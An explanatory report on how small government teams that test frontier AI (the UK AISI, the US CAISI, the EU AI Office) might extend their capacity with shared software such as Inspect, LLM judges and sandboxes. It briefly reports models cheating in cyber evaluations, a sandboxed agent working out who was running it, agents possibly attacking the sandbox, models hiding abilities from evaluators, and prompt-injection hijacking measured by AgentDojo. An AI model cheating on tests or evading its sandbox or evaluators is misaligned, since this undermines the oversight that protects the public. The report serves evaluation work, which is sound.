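# AI tools in small government teams that evaluate frontier AI

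## Government evaluation teams and the work they face

Several governments employ small technical teams to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a counterpart inside its national standards agency, and the European Union has an AI Office that enforces its AI Act. The companies that build frontier models also test them, but a government has reasons to want its own results. An outside team has no product to sell, and a state body can draw on security information when it decides what to test for, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained in October 2024.

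Developers release new models every few weeks, and testing a single model properly can take weeks. Government evaluation teams are interested in open evaluation software, automated grading and AI research assistants because these tools might let a small staff keep up.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, in which a team runs the model under stated conditions and scores the result. Oversight also includes interpreting the results, deciding what to do about them, requiring changes and monitoring the model once people are using it. AISI considered the science of evaluation too young for an evaluation to certify any model as safe.

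### The stages of an evaluation

Work on an evaluation starts with a risk, often well before the model to be tested exists. AISI's staff map how an ability could lead to real harm, such as how skill at coding could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. They then try to name a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some action, and to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing it. In 2024 this was still a goal for AISI rather than its practice. The work matters because without a model of the risk, evaluators can't tell how much danger a score of 60% on a set of chemistry questions indicates.

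Next the team builds tasks. Testing for a large-scale harm directly would be dangerous, so the team tests a proxy and asks specialists whether the proxy is a fair one. The kinds of task differ greatly in what they cost in staff time:

- Question sets are cheap to run once specialists have written them.
- Agent tasks test a model that works in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. The agent either produces the string or does not, so a program can mark the result.
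- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and probe both its abilities and its safeguards. They usually try each scenario only once.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. They are too slow to cover every risk.

All of these need baselines as well, meaning scores on the same tasks from human experts, novices or other models.

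Then the team needs access to the model, preferably before its release. AISI asks developers for a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the means to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular conversations with the engineers who know it best. Much of this access is for the next stage, elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the team may have worded the instructions badly or left out a useful tool. So the staff try different prompts and settings, train the model on similar tasks, get round its safeguards and write scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. They keep the tasks they tune on separate from the tasks they score, because mixing them would overstate the model's ability. AISI conceded that, even with these methods, it was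 far from being able to claim that it could find the most a determined user might get from a model.

Running the tests is mostly automated. An agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and each run produces a full transcript of the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Teams repeat runs because the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Scoring is simple for hidden flags and multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, specialists write a rubric that sets out what a right answer contains, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) applies it. AISI calibrates its judges against marks from human experts. It also favours partial credit for unfinished solutions, because when every model fails a test, evaluators can't tell how close the next one is to passing.

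Before a model arrives, AISI writes up the method, the scoring and the form of the claims it expects to make, and its research directors and outside advisers review the draft. That leaves fewer decisions for the test itself, when time is short. After the test, evaluators have to work out what the scores mean. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes them combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. Such checks are often needed. In a July 2026 blog post, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The team then reports to its own government and to the developer, ideally in time for changes before release.

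How long an evaluation takes depends on how much of it people do by hand. AISI's 2024 scheme had three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, but one to two weeks in total once quality checks and reporting are included. Even when software does all the testing, people's work before and after it can take up most of the time. If the light tests find something worrying, a standard round takes another one to two weeks, with staff tuning the set-up by hand and some expert probing. A full investigation, with complete red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can last several weeks. AISI did not know how often a light test would miss something that a deeper one would catch. If that happens often, an automated first pass saves less time than it appears to.

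### Staff, money and legal powers

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British effort in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate that leaned more towards national security and foreign models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its official page, but most of the published record still uses CAISI. The EU's AI Office dates from 2024.

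AISI had roughly a few dozen people in 2024. Its *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It also lists seven research areas, from cyber misuse to societal resilience. An even split would put about fifteen technical people on each, and they research remedies as well as test models. AISI lacks legal power and tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* nonetheless credits it with real influence inside government, partly through its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI.

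CAISI is much smaller, though one has to infer its size. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. A $10 million loan spread over two years brings the current figure to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at roughly $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 43 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. CAISI probably has a few dozen staff. Comparisons with the UK vary depending on whether they include the loan. AISI has almost six times CAISI's money with the loan counted, and about eight times without it.

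Nearly everyone involved thinks CAISI's budget is too small, but they disagree about how much would be enough. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a request to raise it from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. IFP added up the cost of each duty in the administration's AI Action Plan and arrived at $84 million, or $26 million for a minimal version that would run basic evaluations and drop many secondary tasks. More money would not solve the problem immediately, because the specialists CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, pointed out at the same hearing.

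CAISI has no power to compel anyone either. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and no agency or company has a legal duty to act on its findings. Other parts of the government make some of the decisions that shape its field. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), an executive order has a group of agencies set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share related assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's position has weakened during 2026. The White House removed one director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The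 halt began in June, although a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July.

The EU has the opposite combination, with strong powers and a modest technical staff. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. A commissioner confirmed this in a reply to parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, and added that from August 2026 developers must answer the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them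 when those powers took effect, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. An earlier report, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, put its staff at just over 125, with a plan to recruit 35 more by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to 160. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

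Canada and Australia have their own AI safety institutes, and both have partnerships with AISI. The 2024 agreement with Canada provides for shared expertise and secondments. The partnership with Australia, which the two institutes deepened in May 2026, covers evaluation practice and the exchange of research findings.

### How much there is to test

AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, or rather more than one a month in the two years since its teams began work, according to Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. NIST's press release of May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. One model can undergo several evaluations, so this total does not show that CAISI has tested more models than AISI. The same few dozen people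 at CAISI carry out four kinds of evaluation, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists as automated tests of general ability, national security tests run with other agencies, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and tests of how well agents withstand attack.

The number of frontier models released in 2026 depends on how "frontier" is defined, but AISI alone tested at least nine new models between the spring and September, according to its posts and the developers' own safety documents. They were Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable from Anthropic; GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI; and the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. That is about one every three weeks. The AI Office's workload is better measured by the number of companies. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the Office has sent requests for information to more than 30 providers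 of general-purpose models. If the figure is right, the two enforcement units have little more than two people for each provider.

New releases are only part of the work. In 2024 AISI argued that a team should ideally retest a model after a significant update, when it gains a tool such as web search, or when outsiders find a new way to draw out its abilities. Tests also become too easy as models improve. IFP's budget assumes that a suite of evaluations can run for many years before it needs major changes, so that engineers can move on to other work. That looks optimistic, at least for cyber security. AISI found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, so a suite that is hard enough now may be too easy within a year.

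Evaluating one model can produce thousands of transcripts, because each task may be run many times and under different conditions. Suppose a team runs 100 agent tasks ten times each with the model's safeguards on, and ten times each with them off. That makes 2,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 330 hours, or nine working weeks, to read them, and ten minutes is little for a record that may run to hundreds of pages. At an hour each, fifteen people who did nothing else would need about three and a half weeks, and at the pace of 2026 another model would already need evaluating by then. Reading only a sample saves time but leaves any cheating in the rest undiscovered.

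## What it takes for a tool to multiply a team's work

A testing tool can increase the number of test runs, the number of models a team covers, the depth of its work on each model, and its confidence in the conclusions. A large gain in one can leave the others almost unchanged.

Runs are the easiest to increase, because software can repeat a task all night unattended. Repetition reduces chance error. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and one from 1,000 runs by less than 2. But if the staff forgot to give the agent a tool that a real attacker would have, all 1,000 runs will understate what the model can do, and the team will become more confident in a wrong figure. In 2024 AISI said that its light automated tests could cover many areas quickly, but with low accuracy and little confidence that the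 results showed the most a model could do. It advised against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, and hoped they would indicate what red teaming and uplift studies were likely to find.

A team that triples its capacity can test three times as many models or do three times as much work on each, but not both. Confidence in the results depends partly on how much work goes into each model and partly on things that extra capacity doesn't provide, such as a developer's willingness to hand over a version of the model without safeguards.

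### Evaluation without oversight

Even thorough and accurate testing is only the first part of oversight. European law treats evaluating a model and acting on the results as separate powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask to see the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Mishcon, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). Before a test score can support such a concern, someone has to explain why it indicates a systemic risk, and that argument has to stand up when the Office discusses it with the company.

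A hypothetical team uses software to test every new model on the day of its release, which comes to 100 models a year. Each evaluation produces scores, thousands of transcripts and a list of suspicious behaviour. The team's one group of specialists needs two weeks to interpret the results for each model, so it gets through about 25 models a year, and the other 75 sets of results are still waiting at the end of the year. Those 75 evaluations have protected nobody, and they may even have done harm, because a developer could truthfully announce that a government had tested its model when nobody in government knew what the tests had shown.

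Work can wait a long time for specialist reviewers well before they are fully occupied. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) analyses a team in which AI produces drafts, people review them, and some errors slip through and return later as extra work. Other things being equal, the average wait for a reviewer is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that work already fills. That factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%, so less than a fifth more work makes the wait almost five times as long. Waits also lengthen when jobs vary more in size, so a few evaluations that need redoing can hold up everything behind them even if the typical evaluation has become quicker.

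In the same model, overloaded reviewers sensibly check less, letting more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and looking less closely at the ones they do read. Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results mathematically and had no data from an evaluation team, but most people who have faced a backlog will recognise the temptation. In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing a draft and fixing the errors that review misses takes less human time than doing the job by hand.

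A team with time to interpret its results may still lack the power to act on them, as AISI and CAISI do, and faster tools won't give it that power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even a law requiring evaluation would be insufficient if a model could hide its abilities from the evaluators.

### The multiplier

The multiplier, M, is the amount of work staff can do with a tool divided by the amount the same staff can do without it, at equal quality. It depends on how much of the work the tool takes over, how much faster that part becomes, and how long people spend checking the tool's output.

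Take an amount of work that staff would finish by hand in one unit of time. The tool takes over a share of it, a, and the rest, 1 − a, takes as long as before. Staff get through the automated share s times faster, so that part now takes a/s. Then they check it. The checking cost, c, is the time this takes as a share of the time the automated work would have taken by hand, so checking adds a·c. Adding the three parts gives the new total, and dividing one by that total gives the multiplier:

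M = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s + a·c)

Suppose tools take over 80% of the work and do it 20 times faster. With no checking, the work takes 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 of the original time, so M is about 4.2. If checking takes 10% of the time people used to spend on the work the tools took over, it adds 0.08 and M falls to 3.1. At 30%, M is 2.1. Even with instant tools that need no checking, M can't exceed 5, because people still do the remaining fifth at their old speed.

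Making tools faster soon stops helping much. If tools automate 80% of the work and do it 20 times faster, and checking their output takes 10% as long as the original work, M is 3.1. Making the tools 40 times faster instead raises M to 3.3, while halving the checking time raises it to 3.6 and automating 90% of the work raises it to 4.3. If checking took 95% as long as the original work, tools that were 20 times faster would save no time.

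Without the checking term, the formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of speeding up one part of a computation. Under this law, a claim about a tool's speed means little without the share of the work it covers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to AI in hardware design. There too the tool is 20 times faster, but it takes over only 20% of the work, so the whole job becomes 1.235 times faster.

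The checking time, c, is harder to guess. One estimate comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from law, nursing, finance and other occupations. On 220 of these tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, which makes c about 0.27. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert. If the model does the whole task (a = 1), the formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.6 times once checking is included. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), reaches the same ceiling from the same figures.

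Even 3.6 is too high if some of the work fails the check. Experts rated GPT-5's version better than a human expert's on 39% of the tasks. If people had to redo all the others from scratch, the gain would shrink to 1.12, or to 1.39 if they let the model try repeatedly first. These figures understate the gain from GPT-5, because some of the losing versions were good enough to use. Newer models should fail less often, but a better draft doesn't necessarily take less time to review, so the ceiling could stay the same. For an evaluation team, this means counting the time spent on repairs as well as checks. In the example where M is 3.1, redoing a tenth of the automated work by hand would lower M to 2.5.

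Equal quality is the condition that teams can most easily break without noticing. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and finishes in six, saving 28 more minutes but leaving both errors in the brief. In an experiment, Lijo planted an error in 30% of a set of briefs, each containing nine figures, and had an AI reviewer check them. When told that only 3% of drafts were wrong, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them. When it had the true rate, it missed none. The experiment used a single model and no human reviewers, but it shows why reducing the effort of checking means little unless someone also counts the errors that get through.

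A team can justify checking a tool's work less once the tool has a long enough record without mistakes. By Lijo's reasoning, the team would need to check about 300 items in a row from the same kind of task, and find no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that the tool errs less than 1% of the time. If the team then added a new kind of test or replaced the model behind the tool, it would have reason to start counting again.

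### From hours to models

Suppose evaluating a model takes one person-year. A team of 40 could cover 40 models a year unaided and 125 with M at 3.1. This assumes that staff spend the time they save on more testing, which doesn't happen automatically. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time workers reported saving had almost no correlation with the increase in output they reported.

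In 2026, AISI tested new frontier models at a rate of about one every three weeks, or 17 a year. A team with that workload would have little use for the capacity to test 125, but it could use the tools to test each model in more depth. Forty people have a little over two person-years for each of 17 models, and with the tools they could do work that would otherwise take more than seven. The tools also help when access to a model is brief. Even if the work could be divided perfectly, doing a person-year of it in two weeks would take about 25 people without the tools, but only about eight with them.

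The work per model will probably grow, however, because longer tasks produce longer transcripts and new abilities bring new risks that someone has to understand. How this affects a team of 40 depends on which part of the work grows.

| Work that doubles | Models a year, unaided | Models a year, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 125 |
| Only the work the tools do | 22 | 91 |
| Only the work people still do | 33 | 77 |
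| All of it | 20 | 62 |

The table uses the same example, with 80% of the work automated, a 20-fold speed-up and a checking overhead of 10%. If all the work doubles, the team with tools still covers more models than it once did by hand. But if the work kept doubling every year, the gain would be gone in about 20 months. Growth in the part that people still do slows the assisted team more than growth in the automated part, even though people's part was only a fifth of the original work.

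Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this kind of growth is hard to escape because people have to explain what they want, check the result and correct mistakes. A better AI model reduces the effort this takes per unit of work, but a task twice as large still needs about twice the effort. Liang admits that most of this follows from the paper's assumptions. One is that people have to inspect the output, but sometimes a program can do it, such as when it checks whether an AI found the hidden flag in a cyber test. A more hopeful use of a fast tool is to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. For example, an evaluation team could run each task under many more conditions, which would be worth doing if the team had time to study the results.

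### Four premises

The case for using AI tools to extend a small team depends on four premises:

1. Much of the work can be automated.
2. Checking automated work costs less than doing it.
3. Compute, time and access can grow with the load.
4. The tools' errors are not tied to the models being judged.

The formula includes the share of work automated and the time spent checking it. It leaves out compute, testing time and access, although a shortage of any of these could prevent a team from using the staff time it has freed. It also assumes that the results are of adequate quality, so the argument needs a separate premise about the source of the tools' errors.

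The best reason to expect extensive automation is that so much of an evaluation consists of code and text. People write tasks, set up sandboxes, run agents, mark answers, read transcripts and draft reports, and language models can attempt almost all of this. Teams can also share software, so they don't each have to build the same test. It is less clear how much tools can help with deciding which dangers to look for, judging whether a test is a fair proxy for one of them, and settling what a government should do about the result. These tasks require judgement, often about something new. If they make up half the work and tools can't speed them up, automating everything else would at most double the team's capacity.

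Checking work is often much easier than doing it. Finding a weakness in a computer system may take days, but once an agent has described one, a specialist can try the attack and see whether it works. Likewise, if an LLM judge points to the line where a model cheated, a person can check that line without reading the other several hundred pages. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check. To confirm that a transcript contains no cheating, someone has to read all of it, which is the job the judge was meant to take over. Evaluators deal with both kinds of claim, and when a model is about to be released, the claim that the tests found nothing dangerous may matter most.

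Governments can buy compute faster than they can recruit specialists, and they can run many tests at once. This is the main reason to think testing can grow with the number of models. But long agent tasks can be slow and expensive to run. The developer also usually decides when a team gets access to a model and for how long, and a tool adds no capacity when the team has no model to test.

To reduce errors, a team can choose tools that have little in common with the model under test, such as a judge from a different developer, an open-weight model on its own computers, or an ordinary program where the answer is clear-cut. It can also combine several tools so that one catches what another misses. Suppose two LLM judges each miss 10% of cheating. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of it will get past both, but if they always miss the same cases, 10% still will.

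The most capable tools are themselves frontier models. They learned from much the same data as the models they judge, through similar methods, and sometimes come from the same company. A model used as a judge may therefore miss the same mistakes that the tested model tends to make. A team would soon notice if its tools automated too little or their output took too long to check, because work would pile up. Shared errors would cause no delay, and the judges would agree with one another, so the team might not notice the problem.

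## Inspect and other shared evaluation software

Evaluations of different dangers need much of the same code. A team studying hacking and a team studying biology both have to send instructions to a model, give it tools, isolate what it does, record the results and score them. An evaluation framework is software that does this common work. AISI wrote a framework called Inspect for its own use and made it free to everyone in May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), no state-backed body had released such a platform before, and the government hoped it would lead to a consistent approach to testing around the world. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect while at AISI, wrote in *Case study* (2024) that open code would build trust because outsiders could check the methods. Allaire later founded Meridian Labs, which now develops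 Inspect with the institute.

### One task from start to finish

A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of problems, a solver that tries to answer them, and a scorer that marks the answers. AISI's *Tutorial* includes a capture-the-flag task that takes a little over twenty lines of code, not counting the part that loads the challenges. It runs like this:

1. The dataset supplies a challenge. Each entry holds the instructions for the model, any files it will need, and the flag that counts as the right answer.
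2. Inspect starts a sandbox, in this case a Docker container (a small isolated Linux system), and copies the files into it.
3. The solver starts a loop. The model reads the instructions, reasons about what to try and asks to use a tool. It has two tools here, one for shell commands and one for Python code.
4. Inspect runs the command inside the sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which chooses its next step.
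5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches 30 messages. After a wrong answer the model can try again, up to three attempts in all.
6. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer.
7. Inspect writes a log of the run, which staff can read in a browser or load as a table for analysis.

Staff can replace one part and keep the others, for example by giving the same challenges to a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code instead of the built-in loop. They can also cap the tokens, time or money a run uses. Separate tools such as Inspect Scout and Transect help people search the transcripts afterwards.

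The model usually runs on its developer's servers and only exchanges text with Inspect. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so nothing should happen inside unless Inspect started it. This protection isn't complete. AISI expected in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, that agents might one day try to attack Inspect's own code from within the sandbox.

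### The same task on another company's model

To test a second company's model, staff change the model's name in the command and supply a key for that company's service. One command can also run several tasks on several models, and it resumes where it stopped after an interruption. AISI's *Inspect*, the main documentation, lists connections to more than 20 model providers, and Inspect can also run open-weight models on a team's own machines. The challenges, tools, sandbox and flag-checking stay the same, so a difference in scores should reflect a difference between the models.

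However, other things can change unintentionally. Companies use different formats for tool requests and different settings for how much a model reasons, and Inspect has to translate between them. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists many repairs to these translations in October 2026 alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been repeating tool calls after receiving the result. Grok models reached through one intermediary service had been losing their earlier reasoning between turns. A model that repeats its commands will use up its 30 messages sooner, so its score may fall even though its skill at hacking hasn't changed. New models seem especially prone to such faults. Another repair was for Claude models that Inspect did not yet recognise, which failed with an error when an agent's tools changed.

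By default, Inspect uses the tested model to judge its own answers to open-ended questions. If staff switch to another model without changing this setting, they also change the judge, and the two models' scores are no longer comparable. Staff can avoid this by using one fixed judge for every model. The capture-the-flag task doesn't have this problem because an ordinary program checks for the flag.

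The same instructions can also suit one model better than another. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) accept this risk in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* and use the same untuned instructions for every model. That is reasonable for a public comparison, but a government that wants to know the most a model can do has to adjust the instructions and tools for each one, even when it uses a shared framework.

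### Ready-made tests, sandboxes and the Engineering Playbook

Abbas and colleagues wrote about Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect. AISI set it up with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire introduced the collection in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024, when it had dozens of tests. It had more than 70 by July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. They include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. Most began as published research, and contributors rewrote them to run on Inspect.

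The sandboxing toolkit has three plug-ins, which let teams choose how strongly to isolate an agent. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with and can link several containers for one test. The Kubernetes plug-in starts and stops containers across many machines as demand changes. Proxmox is for the riskiest tests and runs full virtual machines, which are harder to break out of. The toolkit's guide treats isolation as three separate choices: which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the agent can reach over a network. A test of whether an agent can escape needs much more isolation than a test of chemistry knowledge, which may need hardly any.

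An agent can also learn a lot about the team running it without leaving its sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Teams that adopt the plug-ins still have to find and remove clues in their own systems that could reveal this kind of information.

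Inspect and its sandboxes cover only part of what a team needs. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its technical set-up, with links to the code where it was open. AISI explained that other teams had been building this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documented it. The Playbook has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and running tests in a repeatable way |
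| Isolate | Sandboxes that match the level of risk |
| Connect | Software between researchers and model providers, which keeps a record of calls and controls spending |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing, and a way to turn work into a finished application |
| Scale | Use of supercomputers to run and study the largest open-weight models |

A team can adopt one layer without the others. The Connect layer, for example, would help a team that already had sandboxes but couldn't tell which project had spent its money. A guide to using a supercomputer is of little help to a government without one. For parts without open code, the Playbook provides a design, but the team's own engineers have to build it.

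### Who uses Inspect

AISI used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk by Allaire. The notes also list Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the maker of Grok as adopters. If a government shares a test, a developer that uses the same framework can rerun it in the same form to check a finding the developer disputes.

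CAISI, the American institute, also runs its evaluations on Inspect and has built its system for finding cheating on top of it (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete alone, built its own cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. AISI has said that other government institutions use Inspect and the sandboxes for their evaluations, but has not named them.

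Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework when it tried Inspect. After a three-month trial, it decided to retire that framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating effort. It announced the decision in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* in November 2024. Apollo also told AISI that Inspect had features, notably secure sandboxes, that would have taken months to build.

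This is good evidence that experienced teams find Inspect worth using. Apollo's decision to switch is stronger evidence than a list of users, because switching took effort and Apollo had a working alternative. But most of the evidence comes from AISI or groups that work with it, and none of it measures how much staff time Inspect saved. Adoption also took some help from AISI, which assisted CAISI, METR and Apollo in setting up the sandboxes.

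### Testing models together

Governments can share testing as well as software. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff expertise. Later that year they jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before either was deployed. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

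The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a larger group of national institutes, has worked mainly on methods. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out best practice. Exercises like these may save labour later if a smaller institute can copy a method without making all the same mistakes first.

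A joint evaluation saves labour directly only when the partners divide the work. If two teams would each have spent ten weeks of staff time on the same model, they could in principle spend five each, plus the time it takes to agree on the method and the wording of the conclusions. But they lose an independent check, because two separate evaluations that reached the same answer would be stronger evidence than one joint evaluation.

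Teams could also divide the work by publishing their results so that others needn't repeat the tests. Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted logs because organisations were using computing power to reproduce one another's results. Published scores alone are often not enough. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 tests in one version of Inspect Evals, using the evidence tied to that version. They could do so for only 14. Many of the other 110 had working code but lacked other evidence, such as the original answers or the judge's decisions. That evidence may exist elsewhere, and people can still run the tests on new models, but a new run can't show how an old score came about.

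Teams can read the same evidence differently, so someone has to decide which reading fits the risk. One of the tests, AgentDojo, measures how often attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. By the published method, attacks succeeded 21% of the time against a Gemini model and 27% against GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini looked safer. Another method, applied to the same recorded attacks, takes account of whether the agent also did its proper job. It gave 32% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude came first by both methods, so a team that wanted only the safest of the three would not need to choose between them. Qin and Tong regarded the second method as open to question, but a government might well prefer it if it cared about whether agents work well enough to be deployed.

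### How much labour sharing saves

Inspect saves new teams the most work. Without it, their engineers might spend months on sandboxes and logs before they could test anything, as Apollo's experience suggests. AISI gains less, since it did the original work and now spends time helping other users, but it benefits from outsiders' improvements. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

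The programme that adds tests to Inspect Evals gives a rough idea of how much work ready-made tests save. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager and gave them five weeks to rewrite published tests for Inspect. If one test took one person five full weeks, a team that needed 20 of them would save 100 weeks. That is a little over two person-years, or only about 5% of a year's work for a team of 40. The actual saving is probably smaller, because volunteers may not work full time and skilled staff would be quicker.

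If building and maintaining software takes 30% of a team's time, shared software that removed all of that work would give a multiplier, M, of only 1.43. In practice some engineering remains. AISI designed its Kubernetes plug-in around its own infrastructure, and warned in *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* that other organisations may have to adapt it.

Borrowed tests also need checking. The maintainers of Inspect Evals run a strong model on each new test, compare the score with the published one, and investigate if the two differ by more than 5%. The scores often differ because researchers tend not to publish the exact settings they used. To save money, contributors often run only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy. If someone runs 40 of a test's 200 questions, chance alone will typically shift a score near 50% by about eight percentage points, so a correct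 version could easily fail the comparison and a faulty one could pass. The maintainers also read logs to confirm that a model or a person can complete the tasks, which should catch the worst faults. A government planning to base a warning on the result would want to run the whole test and look at the questions itself.

Only specialists can do most of the remaining work. A test published two years ago won't cover a danger that officials identified last month, so AISI still builds its own tasks, including two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) on which it tested seven models in early 2026. Specialists must also judge whether each task is a fair proxy for a real attack, and shared software doesn't speed up that judgment.

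### Public tests and training data

Anyone can read a public test, including the companies whose models it measures. Its questions and answers may accidentally end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Abbas and colleagues call this a persistent problem and note that there is no standard way to use a private test without risking a leak.

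Training on test material can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A model that has seen the solutions to a set of hacking challenges will look more dangerous, which wastes staff time on a false alarm but is the safer mistake. A model that has trained on the harmful requests in AgentHarm may refuse those requests but still accept similar ones worded differently. It will then look safer than it is, and the team may miss a real danger.

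A team can share its evaluation software and keep the questions secret, because Inspect reads datasets from private files as easily as from public websites. The prompts still pass through a developer's servers when the model runs there. Secrecy also removes much of the saving from sharing, because the team has to write the secret questions itself. Trusted governments could exchange questions in confidence, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely, and outside researchers still couldn't check the test.

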